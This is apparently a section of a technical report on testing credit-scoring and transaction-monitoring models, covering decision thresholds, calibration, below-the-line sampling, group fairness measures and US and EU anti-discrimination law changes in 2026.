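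### Checking the code

Few real applicants score exactly 0.10, so the tester can bypass the model and send chosen scores straight to the software that makes the decision.

| Score sent to the software | Correct result | Likely cause of a wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0999 | Approve | The software rounds scores before comparing them |
| 0.1000 | Decline | The code has "above" where the policy has "at or above" |
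| 0.1001 | Decline | Somebody has set the limit higher than 0.10 |
| 5 | Error message | The software accepts a percentage as if it were a probability |
| No score | Refer to a person | The software treats a missing score as a low one |

Rounding can change who is declined. If the threshold is 0.1 and the software rounds scores to two decimal places, it declines everyone from 0.095 upwards, so the effective threshold is lower than the one the lender approved. Computers also store most decimal fractions inexactly. In standard floating-point arithmetic, 0.3 minus 0.2 comes out slightly below 0.1, so a score that should equal the threshold can end up on the wrong side of it. The policy should state how many decimal places count.

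A missing score is more dangerous. Many programming languages record a failed calculation as "not a number", and testing whether that value is at or above 0.10 returns false. Code that declines applicants who score at or above 0.10 and approves everyone else will approve applicants the model could not score.

Testers can check a whole system in a similar way. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which regulates the city's banks, did so in a review of systems that look for signs of money laundering. According to its *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), the reviewers rebuilt the banks' detection rules from the written specifications and compared the resulting alerts with those from the live systems. Most of the rules worked as intended. HKMA recommends the method for finding wrongly configured thresholds, faulty data mapping and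 incorrect transaction codes, which may not be visible to managers on a dashboard.

These tests are conventional re-performance, and they need no tolerance for error because the specification determines the correct result for every score. They cannot show whether the specified threshold is a good one.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

The profit calculation behind the lender's tolerance also works for a single applicant. If p is now that person's probability of defaulting, a good loan earns G and a default loses L, approval is worth on average

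G × (1 − p) − L × p

Declining is worth nothing, so the lender should approve only when this amount is positive, which means when

p < G / (G + L)

With the lender's figures, the limit is 400 / (400 + 3,600), or 0.10. The lender breaks even on average on applicants at exactly 0.10, so it could reasonably have chosen to approve them.

A tester should repeat the calculation with current figures. If the lender recovers less from defaulters and its loss rises to 4,600, the threshold falls to 400 / 5,000, or 0.08. The calculation should include only costs that depend on the decision. The lender needs 120 per loan for staff and funding, which is why it set its tolerance at 7%. If declining an applicant would save the whole 120, the threshold should also be 0.07, because approval is then worth 280 − 4,000p. If the lender would spend the 120 anyway, 0.10 is correct. The correct threshold is probably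 between the two, since funding costs rise with each loan and salaries mostly do not.

A single threshold also assumes that every loan has the same gain and loss. scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for a free machine-learning library, includes a card-fraud example without that assumption. Accepting a legitimate payment earns 2% of its amount, and accepting a fraudulent one loses the full amount. Refusing a legitimate payment costs €5, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth €50. For a payment of A euros, these figures imply refusal when the probability of fraud exceeds

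(0.02A + 5) / (1.02A + 55)

The threshold is about 5.7% for a €50 payment and 2.3% for a €1,000 payment. A lender whose loans vary widely in size may also need several thresholds, and the tester would have to check the code at each one.

The formula includes only the lender's losses. Declining a good applicant costs the lender 400 in lost profit, but the applicant may go without a car and the job that depends on having one. The formula also omits the threshold's effect on the approval rates of different groups.

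### Calibration near the threshold

The formula uses the applicant's true probability of default, but the lender has only a score. A threshold of 0.10 is therefore right only if about 10% of the applicants who score 0.10 go on to default. This agreement between scores and observed frequencies is called calibration. The simplest check is to add up all the scores, which gives the predicted number of defaults, and compare the total with the number that occurred. For the invented lender, the two numbers match exactly.

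| Invented score band | Applicants | Average score | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.08 | 850 | 0.048 | 40.8 | 44 |
| 0.08 to just under 0.10 | 120 | 0.090 | 10.8 | 9 |
| 0.10 to just under 0.12 | 100 | 0.110 | 11.0 | 9 |
| 0.12 and above | 430 | 0.266 | 114.4 | 115 |
| All | 1,500 | 0.118 | 177.0 | 177 |

Errors that cancel out do not show in the total. The model predicted 11 defaults among the 100 applicants just above the threshold, but only 9 defaulted. If it overstates the risk of each of them by 0.02, all 100 should have scored below 0.10, and the lender should have approved them. They are 19% of the applicants it declined. The same error would not change the decision for an applicant who scored 0.40.

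The lender has little money at stake in this band. Approving all 100 applicants would lose 4,000 if 11 of them defaulted and earn 4,000 if 9 did, a loss or gain of 40 per person. Profit is always close to zero near a break-even threshold, so a lender that watches only its profits is unlikely to notice the mistake. The mistake matters more to the 91 applicants who were refused loans they would have repaid.

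It is still not clear that the model is wrong about them. At 95% confidence, 9 defaults in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 16%. Suppose the true rate in the band is 9% and the scores average 11%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the tester would need roughly 1,800 applicants in this narrow band, which is more than the whole test set contains. A real lender would have even less data, because it wouldn't know whether the applicants it declined would have defaulted.

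The tester can make the estimate more precise in several ways. Combining several years of loans adds cases but mixes different economic conditions. Widening the band also adds cases, but a band from 0.05 to 0.20 could again hide errors that cancel out. Fitting a smooth curve of default rates against scores lets applicants on both sides of 0.10 contribute to the estimate there, provided that the true relationship is smooth. If the estimate is still too imprecise, the tester should report the range rather than a pass.

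Another approach is to ignore the formula and look for the threshold that would have earned the most. On the invented test set, the lender would have earned 164,000 with a threshold of 0.08, 176,000 with 0.10 and 180,000 with 0.12. The 4,000 advantage of 0.12 over 0.10 would disappear if one more of the 100 applicants in the band had defaulted.

The scikit-learn tutorial shows how unstable a search for the lowest-cost threshold can be. It uses a German dataset of 1,000 borrowers, 300 of them bad credit risks, and counts accepting a bad risk as five times as costly as refusing a good one. These costs imply a threshold of 1/6, or about 0.17 (the tutorial gives 1/5). The tutorial notes that a lender could safely calculate the threshold this way if the model were calibrated and the data were representative and plentiful. A search that repeatedly fitted the model on part of the training data and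 checked it on the rest selected 0.03. On separate test data, this threshold reduced the total cost to 143, from 209 at the default of 0.5. A search on the same data used to train the model selected 0.25, which the tutorial attributes to overfitting.

The tutorial does not report the test cost at the formula's threshold of 0.17, so the formula might have done as well as the search. But the wide gap between 0.17 and the search's 0.03 suggests that the scores are poor estimates of probability or that there are too few data to show which threshold is better. A tester can make this comparison for any model with known costs, as long as the search uses cases the model was not trained on.

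### Finding where decisions change

A tester can also study how the model responds to particular inputs. The simplest method is to take a real application, change one input in small steps and record the score at each step. If income rises and everything else stays the same, the estimated risk of default should normally fall or stay level. A relationship that never reverses direction is called monotonic.

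Suppose an invented applicant scores 0.104 with an income of 30,000, 0.098 with 31,000 and 0.103 with 34,000. The lender would decline the applicant at the lowest income, approve them after a small pay rise and decline them again after a larger one, which would be hard for a loan officer to justify. The model may have learned a quirk of a few borrowers in the training data, so the tester should check whether other applicants show the same pattern.

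Before running such checks, somebody who understands lending must decide which way each input should move the score. This is easy for income or missed payments but harder for the number of bank accounts, because having none and having fifteen may both be signs of trouble. Changing only one input can also create an unlikely applicant, such as a part-time cleaner who earns 300,000. Developers can build some kinds of model so that the score never rises with income, and the tester then only has to confirm that the restriction works.

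Extreme values are worth testing too. An OCC handbook booklet advised trying them to find the limits within which a model is effective. The OCC withdrew the booklet in April 2026, but the advice is still sound. A model's training data may contain no incomes of zero or ten million, but the model will usually produce a score for them anyway.

These checks leave out most combinations of inputs. The German credit dataset has 20 inputs, and testing five values of each in every combination would take 5^20 cases, or about 95 trillion. Scoring a million cases a second would take about three years, and nobody would know the right decision for most of the invented applicants.

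Testers therefore search for borderline cases instead of trying every possible input. They can start with two similar applicants, one approved and one declined, and create a third whose income, debts and other figures lie halfway between theirs. The tester then pairs the new applicant with whichever of the original two received the opposite decision, and repeats the step. After ten steps, the gap between the remaining pair is about a thousandth of the original, yet the lender would still approve one and decline the other. The method doesn't work directly for inputs such as occupation, which have no halfway point.

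Almost any threshold will separate some people who are nearly identical, so finding such a pair is not in itself evidence of a fault. A loan officer has to look at what changed the score and judge whether it is a good reason. Akbarova and colleagues describe newer tools for ordinary software that find boundaries without human guidance by measuring how much the output changes between nearby inputs, but note that people must still interpret the results. To test whether a language model could help, they asked 27 software professionals to rate explanations of 20 boundary pairs written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and 63.5% of the ratings were favourable. One explanation, for a function that handles dates, contained an invented claim and received low ratings for usefulness. A false explanation of a credit model's decision would be harder to spot because there is no written rule to check it against.

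Weißl and colleagues built a more elaborate search method for testing image classifiers. Their tool, Mimicry, first posted in 2024, uses an image generator trained on the same kind of pictures as the classifier. The tool generates an image that the classifier labels correctly, such as a handwritten 5, and finds the classifier's second most likely label, perhaps 6. It then blends features of a generated 6 into the 5. An optimiser adjusts the blend, with separate settings for features such as shape, texture and colour, until the classifier gives the two labels nearly equal probability.

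The researchers compared Mimicry with two earlier tools, Sinvad and DeepJanus, on five image collections that ranged from handwritten digits to photographs of animals. Each tool could use up to 15,000 classifier predictions per borderline image. DeepJanus could not handle the two most complex collections. Mimicry came closest to an even split on all five, although its small lead over Sinvad on the digits could be due to chance. On the photographs, the original label was no longer among the classifier's top two for 7% of Mimicry's images, compared with 59% of Sinvad's. Mimicry was slower, taking about 79 seconds per digit compared with 3 for Sinvad.

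People had trouble recognising many of the generated images. For each collection, about 20 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, chose the labels they could recognise in a sample of images. They found some valid label in 96.5% of cases for Mimicry's digits and 71.1% for its photographs. For the photographs, they picked one of the two labels that Mimicry was blending only 25.2% of the time. When people cannot tell what a picture shows, the classifier's uncertainty about that picture is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a real photograph.

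A lender that adapted this method would face a similar problem, because its generator might produce a 19-year-old with 15 years in the same job. An experienced loan officer would need to remove such cases before anyone drew conclusions from the rest. The study covered only image classifiers, so it does not show how well the method would work on loan applications. This kind of search also cannot supply an error rate. The tool deliberately looks for difficult cases, and the number it finds depends partly on how long it runs, so the tester cannot use that number in the formula for an upper confidence limit.

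### Sampling above and below the line

Banks that monitor payments for money laundering have developed a way to test a threshold with random samples. Their systems raise alerts about unusual transactions, analysts investigate the alerts, and the bank reports the suspicious ones to the authorities. *Threshold tuning of transaction monitoring models* (Vis, 2022), a master's thesis written with the Dutch bank Rabobank, gives the example of a rule that raises an alert when a customer forwards more than 90% of a deposit within seven days. A launderer who waits eight days does not trigger it. Other systems use a threshold on a model's score instead of a number of days, but in both cases the threshold separates transactions that raise alerts from those that do not.

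The bank cannot simply compare alerts with outcomes because, as the OCC's withdrawn booklet pointed out, nobody can measure how much suspicious activity took place. The booklet described two tests the bank can use instead. In above-the-line testing, the bank reviews its alerts and counts those that were false, those that analysts passed on for closer review and those that led to a report. In below-the-line testing, it has people examine a sample of the activity that raised no alert, to see whether the rate of missed cases is within its tolerance. These reviewers judge whether activity is suspicious and do not prove a crime, so two of them may disagree about the same payment.

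Suppose a bank has 50,000 transactions below the line. Analysts examine a random sample of 300 and find three that should have raised an alert. The best estimate is that the system missed 1%, or 500 transactions. The 95% upper confidence limit is 2.6%, or about 1,300. If the bank's tolerance for that upper limit were 1%, it would fail, because a sample of 300 can meet that tolerance only if it contains no missed cases.

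A miss rate of 1% is weak evidence that the system works, because most payments are innocent and the rate would be low even if the system flagged nothing. Suppose the same bank had 2,000 alerts, of which 400 proved suspicious. The system then caught 44% of suspicious cases (400 of 900) if it missed 500, and 24% (400 of 1,700) if it missed 1,300. Vis ran experiments with both measures, the share of unflagged transactions that are suspicious and the share of suspicious transactions that the system catches. A bank should report both, because a manager who sees only the first could believe that the system finds nearly everything.

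The same sampling can help a bank choose a new threshold, but the reviews take time. Vis compared five ways of choosing which thresholds to test, using synthetic data for which the true threshold was known. The best method overall starts in the middle of the range and uses a sample to decide whether to look higher or lower, halving the range each time. With 20 possible thresholds, it needs at most about five samples. It required the fewest reviews and ended close to the true threshold. But an unlucky early sample can send the search into the wrong half, and Vis recommends further experiments, preferably on real transactions.

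The tester must also decide how far below the threshold to sample. Vis considered sampling all transactions below it and sampling only a band next to it. The band is useful when a bank is considering a small change to the threshold, because it contains the transactions whose classification would change. It is a poor way to find suspicious transactions that are wrongly scored far below the threshold. A launderer who uses false invoices may look like an ordinary importer and receive such a score, and one who has worked out where the threshold is can stay well below it.

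The hypothetical bank could split its sample, taking 150 of the 5,000 transactions nearest the threshold and 150 of the other 45,000. If all three missed cases came from the first group, the bank would have good reason to consider a lower threshold. But finding no missed cases in the second sample would still be compatible with up to about 890 among the 45,000. The bank would need a larger sample to rule that out, and lowering the threshold slightly would not catch those cases.

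Machine learning adds another threshold to test. HKMA describes a bank that uses a model to score the alerts from its monitoring system. Analysts review the high-risk alerts, and the system closes the low-risk ones automatically. Staff check a sample of the closed alerts, and the bank tracks the percentage of alerts that the system closed wrongly. This is below-the-line testing of the model, but it covers only transactions that had already raised an alert, so it can't find those the monitoring system missed.

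Official requirements are broader than these methods. New York State's Part 504 (Justia's text, as of March 2024) requires covered institutions to test their monitoring programmes before and after introducing them, as relevant to each programme. They must also document their thresholds and keep analysing whether they remain relevant. The regulation does not mention above- or below-the-line sampling. HKMA's *Transaction Monitoring, Screening and Suspicious Transaction Reporting* (2023) names both as tools that banks may consider, and expects banks to test any new or changed threshold.

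Testing a threshold is of little use if the bank ignores the result. U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts its system could produce, and in 2009 its anti-money-laundering officer warned that staff were "stretched dangerously thin". The bank investigated samples of transactions that fell just outside its alert limits. According to the Justice Department, it regularly found that it should have reported more than 25% of them, and in some cases as many as 80%. FinCEN (2018), the US Treasury's financial crime agency, found that the bank kept the caps and stopped the testing.

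## Choosing and calculating group fairness measures

The hypothetical lender applies the same threshold to all 1,500 applicants, but it approves 70% of those in group A and 54% of those in group B. This gap is unfair under some reasonable definitions of fairness but not under others. Testers of rule-based controls seldom have to choose a definition, because they usually only check whether the rule refers to a characteristic that the law forbids it to use.

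### Checking the inputs

The lender's old debt limit used only debt and income, so a tester could see at once that it did not refer to race or sex. For a model, the tester goes through the list of inputs. In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate by race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and a few other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applies the Act through Regulation B. The latest amendment, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age, as long as being elderly does not count against an applicant. The system may not use any other prohibited characteristic.

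The tester should also trace each input to its source, because a field called "customer segment" may come from a marketing database that sorts people by sex. Otherwise the test is conventional. It has a right answer and needs no tolerance.

A model can pass the test and still treat groups differently, because permitted inputs may be proxies that carry much of the same information as a forbidden one. *Fairness Adequacy Test for Machine Learning Systems* (Akinola, 2025) gives postcodes and measures of school quality as examples. Suppose 400 of the invented lender's applicants live in one district, and 320 of them belong to group B. If the model adds 0.02 to the score of everyone in the district, it raises the scores of 64% of group B and 8% of group A, although it has no record of anyone's group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan,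 2016) also notes that a scoring rule without access to people's groups can still be biased between them.

A tester can look for proxies by trying to predict each applicant's group from the model's inputs. If the predictions are much better than guesswork, the inputs contain information about group membership. That doesn't make them improper, since income, for example, may differ between the groups and also help to predict repayment. The tester can ask the developers to refit the model without a suspect input. If dropping the district barely affects the accuracy of the scores but raises approvals in group B, the lender will struggle to justify keeping it.

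To calculate group fairness measures, the tester must know which group each applicant belongs to, even though the model must not use that information. A lender that deletes the information can't find out whether its model treats the groups differently.

### The main measures

Most group measures come from counting decisions and outcomes separately for each group. As before, a "positive" is a prediction of default, and the example assumes that every outcome is known.

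| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Approved ÷ all applicants | 700 / 1,000 = 70.0% | 270 / 500 = 54.0% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Good applicants declined ÷ all good applicants | 230 / 900 = 25.6% | 176 / 423 = 41.6% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Defaulters approved ÷ all defaulters | 30 / 100 = 30.0% | 23 / 77 = 29.9% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Defaulters declined ÷ all declined | 70 / 300 = 23.3% | 54 / 230 = 23.5% |
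| Default rate among approved | Defaulters approved ÷ all approved | 30 / 700 = 4.3% | 23 / 270 = 8.5% |

The impact ratio is one group's approval rate divided by the highest approval rate of any group. Here it is 54 / 70, or 0.77. A ratio of 1 means that the groups have equal approval rates, which is called statistical parity.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) formally defines the other common conditions. Error rate balance means that the groups have the same FPR and the same FNR. The lender fails this condition because it is much more likely to refuse a good applicant in group B than one in group A. Predictive parity means that the groups have the same PPV. The lender very nearly meets it, since about 23% of the applicants it declines in each group would have defaulted.

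Calibration between groups means that people with the same score default at the same rate, regardless of group. Kleinberg and colleagues use a stricter version that also requires this rate to equal the score. A model can be calibrated in this sense and still fail predictive parity. For example, if most declined applicants score 0.11 in one group and 0.40 in the other, the PPVs will differ even though every score is accurate.

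The lender's model may have a calibration problem that the PPV doesn't show. Approved applicants in group B defaulted at a rate of 8.5%, so accurate scores for them would average about 0.085. Their actual average is almost certainly lower, because only 120 of the 970 approved applicants scored 0.08 or above. The model probably scores some people in group B too low, although with only 23 defaults the difference could be due to chance. Correcting those scores would mean declining more people in group B, even though the model already refuses the group's good applicants too often.

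For each group, a real lender could calculate only two of the five measures, the approval rate and the default rate among approved applicants. The others depend on whether declined applicants would have repaid.

Other definitions of fairness concern individuals. Individual fairness requires similar decisions for similar applicants, so somebody must decide which differences matter. Counterfactual fairness requires that an applicant would have received the same decision if they had belonged to the other group. Akinola alters characteristics such as race or gender in the data to see how a model's outputs change. But if the model doesn't use the characteristic, changing that field alone has no effect. The tester would also have to estimate how the person's income, address and schooling would have differed, which requires a theory of cause and effect that is hard to verify.

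### Why the measures conflict

The lender's PPV and FNR are almost equal across the groups, but its FPRs are far apart. This follows from arithmetic. Take a group of N applicants, of whom a share p will default. The model catches a share (1 − FNR) of the defaulters, so it declines N × p × (1 − FNR) of them. For every defaulter it declines, it also declines (1 − PPV) / PPV good applicants. Multiplying these two amounts gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the number of good applicants, N × (1 − p), gives Chouldechova's identity:

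FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

| Invented lender | p / (1 − p) | (1 − PPV) / PPV | 1 − FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.111 | 3.286 | 0.700 | 25.6% |
| Group B | 0.182 | 3.259 | 0.701 | 41.6% |

Almost all of the gap comes from the default rates, which are 10% in group A and 15.4% in group B. As long as those rates differ, the lender cannot equalise PPV, FNR and FPR at once. If the lender kept group B's PPV at 23.5% and lowered its FPR to 25.6%, the group's FNR would have to rise to 57%, meaning the model would miss more than half of its defaulters.

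Chouldechova used the identity to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that its high-risk ratings were about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, which covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With equal PPVs and FNRs, that difference alone would make the FPR about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, which pushed the ratio closer to two.

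Kleinberg and colleagues prove a related result about scores before a threshold is applied. They consider three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, the average score among people who have the outcome is the same in both groups, and so is the average score among people who don't. No scoring method can meet all three unless prediction is perfect or the groups have the same underlying rate of the outcome.

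A short calculation for the lending case shows why. Let x be the average score of defaulters and y the average score of good applicants, with both averages the same in the two groups. Calibrated scores add up to the number of defaults in each group, so

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

which rearranges to p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so p must be the same too. The exception is perfect prediction, where x is 1, y is 0 and the division is impossible. Near misses don't help much, because meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates. The result also applies to human judgement, so replacing the model with loan officers wouldn't avoid it.

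A tester should therefore object to any set of pass criteria that demands equality on every measure. But the theorem doesn't justify every gap or establish how large a gap is acceptable, and a more accurate model can reduce the number of good applicants refused in both groups. A group's default rate can also depend on how lenders treated it. If earlier lenders charged people in group B higher interest, some of them may have defaulted because of the larger payments. Similarly, recidivism in the crime data usually means a new arrest, so heavier policing of one group can raise its recorded rate.

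### The case for each measure

The best argument for the impact ratio is that it doesn't depend on recorded outcomes. If past discrimination affected who defaulted, or who got the chance to repay, it will also affect the other measures. The ratio also shows directly who receives loans, and a real lender can calculate it on the day of the decision. The main objection is that it ignores whether people can repay. The lender could raise group B's approval rate to 70% by approving another 80 of its applicants at random, but this would leave more of them with debts they can't afford. Chouldechova considers statistical parity well suited to employment or admissions, where equal proportions may be desirable or legally required, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

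A test for equal error rates assesses the decision from the applicant's side. In the invented data, an applicant who would have repaid has a 42% chance of refusal in group B, compared with 26% in group A. This gap is the hardest to defend to the people affected, because they have done nothing to deserve it. However, the lender cannot know at the time who will repay. If the groups have different mixes of risk, even accurate scores and a single threshold will usually produce unequal error rates. To remove the gap, the lender would have to treat people with the same score differently or change how well the model distinguishes risks in one of the groups.

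The case for calibration is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. If a score of 0.10 meant a 7% risk in one group and 14% in the other, a loan officer who noticed would have a reason to take the applicant's group into account, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out. But a careless or malicious lender can easily meet this condition. If it ignored everything it knew about individuals in group B and gave all 500 the group's average risk, 0.154, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, and the lender would decline all 500 applicants, including the 423 who would have repaid. Predictive parity has the further weakness of covering only declined applicants. The invented lender meets it almost exactly, even though the default rate among approved applicants is twice as high in group B.

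The choice of measure should depend on how the decision affects people and which outcomes the organisation can observe. A lender with real data could reasonably plan to set a tolerance for the impact ratio and report default rates among approved applicants in each group. If it approves a random sample of applicants whom the model would decline, it can use that sample to estimate false positive rates too. The organisation must commit to the plan before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, on the invented test set, a manager could choose whether to report a gap of 0.1 percentage points in PPV or one of 16 points in FPR.

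### What a higher threshold would do

The lender could also keep the model and change the decision threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.12 would add 60 approvals in group A and 40 in group B.

| Invented lender | Threshold 0.10 | Threshold 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, group A | 70% | 76% |
| Approval rate, group B | 54% | 62% |
| Impact ratio | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Refusal rate, group B ÷ group A | 1.53 | 1.58 |

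Lending to these 100 extra applicants would cost the lender 4,000 if 11 defaulted, as their scores predict, or earn it 4,000 if 9 did, as in the test set. Either amount is small compared with the 176,000 the lender earns at the current threshold.

It is less clear whether the change makes lending fairer. The gap between the approval rates narrows from 16 percentage points to 14, and the impact ratio rises. But applicants in group B were 1.53 times as likely to be refused as those in group A before the change, and are 1.58 times as likely after it. The impact ratio tends to rise as a lender approves more people, and it reaches 1 when everybody gets a loan. The tester should report both approvals and refusals, because an organisation could otherwise report only the one that makes the change look better.

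A separate threshold for group B would cost even less. Ten more approvals in that group would raise its approval rate to 56% and the impact ratio to 0.80. If the lender chose the ten applicants closest to the current threshold, the expected loss would be no more than a few hundred. Equalizing false positive rates would cost more, because the lender would have to approve another 68 good applicants in group B, and only 40 people in that group score between 0.10 and 0.12. It would therefore have to approve some applicants who score above 0.12, where the average loan loses at least 80.

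Separate thresholds are the cheaper option but carry the greater legal risk. If the groups differ by race or sex, separate thresholds make the decision depend directly on a prohibited characteristic. US lawyers call this disparate treatment, and the CFPB states that considering such a characteristic when evaluating an application would typically violate ECOA. Lenders used to be able to help particular groups through special purpose credit programs, which ECOA allows for people who would otherwise be unable to get credit, but since July 2026 for-profit lenders cannot use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. A single higher threshold avoids disparate treatment because it applies to everyone.

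### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Another option is to look for a model that predicts about as well but has a smaller adverse effect on the disadvantaged group. Lawyers call such a model a less discriminatory alternative. These models often exist because developers can combine inputs in many ways that give similar overall accuracy but different results for individual applicants.

The search starts with a list of reasonable changes, such as dropping a suspected proxy, adding records of rent payments or fitting a different type of model. The developers build each version, and the tester calculates its profit, default rate and impact ratio on the same cases. Suppose one version replaces the applicant's district with rent records. Its profit on the test set is 175,000, compared with 176,000 for the current model, and its impact ratio is 0.83. The lender would need a good reason to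 keep the current model for an extra 1,000 in profit.

The lender should decide in advance how much profit or accuracy it would give up. Otherwise it can reject every alternative for losing slightly too much of either. It should also check the chosen version on new data, because the best result from 50 versions will partly reflect luck. The search should include the threshold and the loan terms, since a smaller loan might suit an applicant the lender would otherwise refuse.

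Regulation B used to recognise claims of disparate impact, which challenge a neutral practice because of its unequal effects. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that a lender could defend such a practice if it met a legitimate business need that less disparate means could not reasonably achieve. This gave US lenders a direct reason to look for such means, because a documented search helped to show that none existed.

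The search itself now needs some legal care. The CFPB objects to disparate-impact liability partly because it may lead lenders to consider protected characteristics when they design their policies. A lender that picks a model because it approves more people of a particular race could face that criticism, even though the model would apply the same rules to every application. Choosing a version mainly because it drops a weak or irrelevant input is easier to defend. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) interprets the amended rule as still allowing lenders to monitor outcomes by group, and to estimate applicants' groups from other data for that purpose.

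### The four-fifths rule

The most common tolerance for the impact ratio is 0.80. It comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which four US agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The hypothetical lender would fall short with a ratio of 0.77 but not with 0.82.

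The four-fifths rule is a rough guide to which hiring practices to examine more closely. A ratio below 0.80 doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, because the employer may be able to justify the practice, and a higher ratio doesn't rule it out. The guidelines were written for employment, so a lender that uses 0.80 is applying the threshold outside its intended setting. New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools also uses impact ratios.

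The rule is a poor guide when nearly everyone is approved. If a lender approved 99% of one group and 95% of another, the impact ratio would be 0.96, well above the rule's threshold, although people in the second group would be five times as likely to be refused. The ratio also does not account for sample size, so a separate statistical test is needed.

The guidelines may soon disappear from federal employment policy. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the US executive branch, concluded on 9 June that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The Justice Department says the guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026) reports that the federal government's personnel office removed its references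 to them on 31 July.

National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes a plan to issue a final rule in November 2026 that would withdraw the guidelines' interpretive parts, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent the proposed withdrawal to the White House for review. No final rule appeared to be out by early December.

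Title VII's disparate-impact provisions would remain in force if the guidelines were withdrawn, because they are in the statute, and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still rely on them. National Law Review notes that employers would lose an officially approved method of showing that a selection test is related to the job. They would still have to prove that it is if a challenge shifted the burden of proof to them. Courts may continue to use the guidelines' principles, so an employer that destroys its test records could lack the evidence to defend a test.

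### US lending law since July 2026

Federal credit rules have changed further than employment law. On 21 July 2026, an amendment to Regulation B removed the "effects test", which had recognised disparate-impact claims since 1977, and the rule now says that the test does not apply under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). The CFPB argues that the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics but, unlike the main employment and housing laws, does not mention the effects of a practice. The earlier rule relied on congressional committee reports from the 1970s, and the bureau considers the statute's text more important.

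Individuals submitted most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal, and most of the comments opposed it. Many opponents considered disparate-impact claims especially important for decisions involving AI. A model can disadvantage a group without leaving any record of intent. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports the same concern about AI among consumer advocates and Democratic lawmakers. Supporters of the proposal replied that fear of disparate-impact claims discouraged lenders from trying new policies, including some that could widen access to credit.

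Intentional discrimination, including the deliberate use of proxies, remains illegal. A neutral input breaks the amended rule if someone designed or applied it to help or harm people because of a protected characteristic. The lender's use of districts could therefore be lawful under the rule if the developers included them to predict default, but unlawful if they included them to keep group B out. Approval rates alone would not show why the developers included the districts, so a tester would need to inspect design documents, emails and the recorded reasons for choosing each input.

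Two lawsuits challenge the change. Two fair-lending organisations and two private consultancies filed the first in Washington on 27 May. Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) lists their arguments, including that the bureau exceeded its authority and failed to follow required procedures. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) gives a timetable for written arguments that runs to 12 January 2027 and expects the losing side to appeal. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them.

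Lenders still face disparate-impact claims under other laws. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that it allows such claims. Husch Blackwell names California, New York and Massachusetts among the states whose laws also allow them. Borrowers can also ask a court to reject the bureau's reading of ECOA, since courts have the final say on what the Act means and the Supreme Court has not decided whether it allows disparate-impact claims. The amended rule therefore gives lenders little reason to stop measuring group outcomes, particularly if they offer mortgages or operate in several states.

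EU law is broader than the amended US credit rule. It prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. In consumer credit, this prohibition covers race and sex, while the EU's equality rules on age, religion and disability mainly concern employment. EU law has no general equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so a court must judge both the disadvantage and the justification. From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will also require providers of high-risk credit-scoring systems to examine their data for possible biases.

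## Checking whether a fairness result can be relied on

A tester needs only one case to prove that a rule declines applicants because of their sex. The invented lender's impact ratio of 0.77 is weaker evidence because it is an estimate from 1,500 applicants, and another 1,500 would have given a somewhat different figure. The estimate also depends on knowing each applicant's group and getting an honest sample from the lender.

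### Ratios and significance tests

The impact ratio measures the size of a gap, while a significance test assesses whether chance could easily have produced it. The usual test for two approval rates, a and b, divides the gap between them by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that random variation alone would produce:

z = (a − b) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

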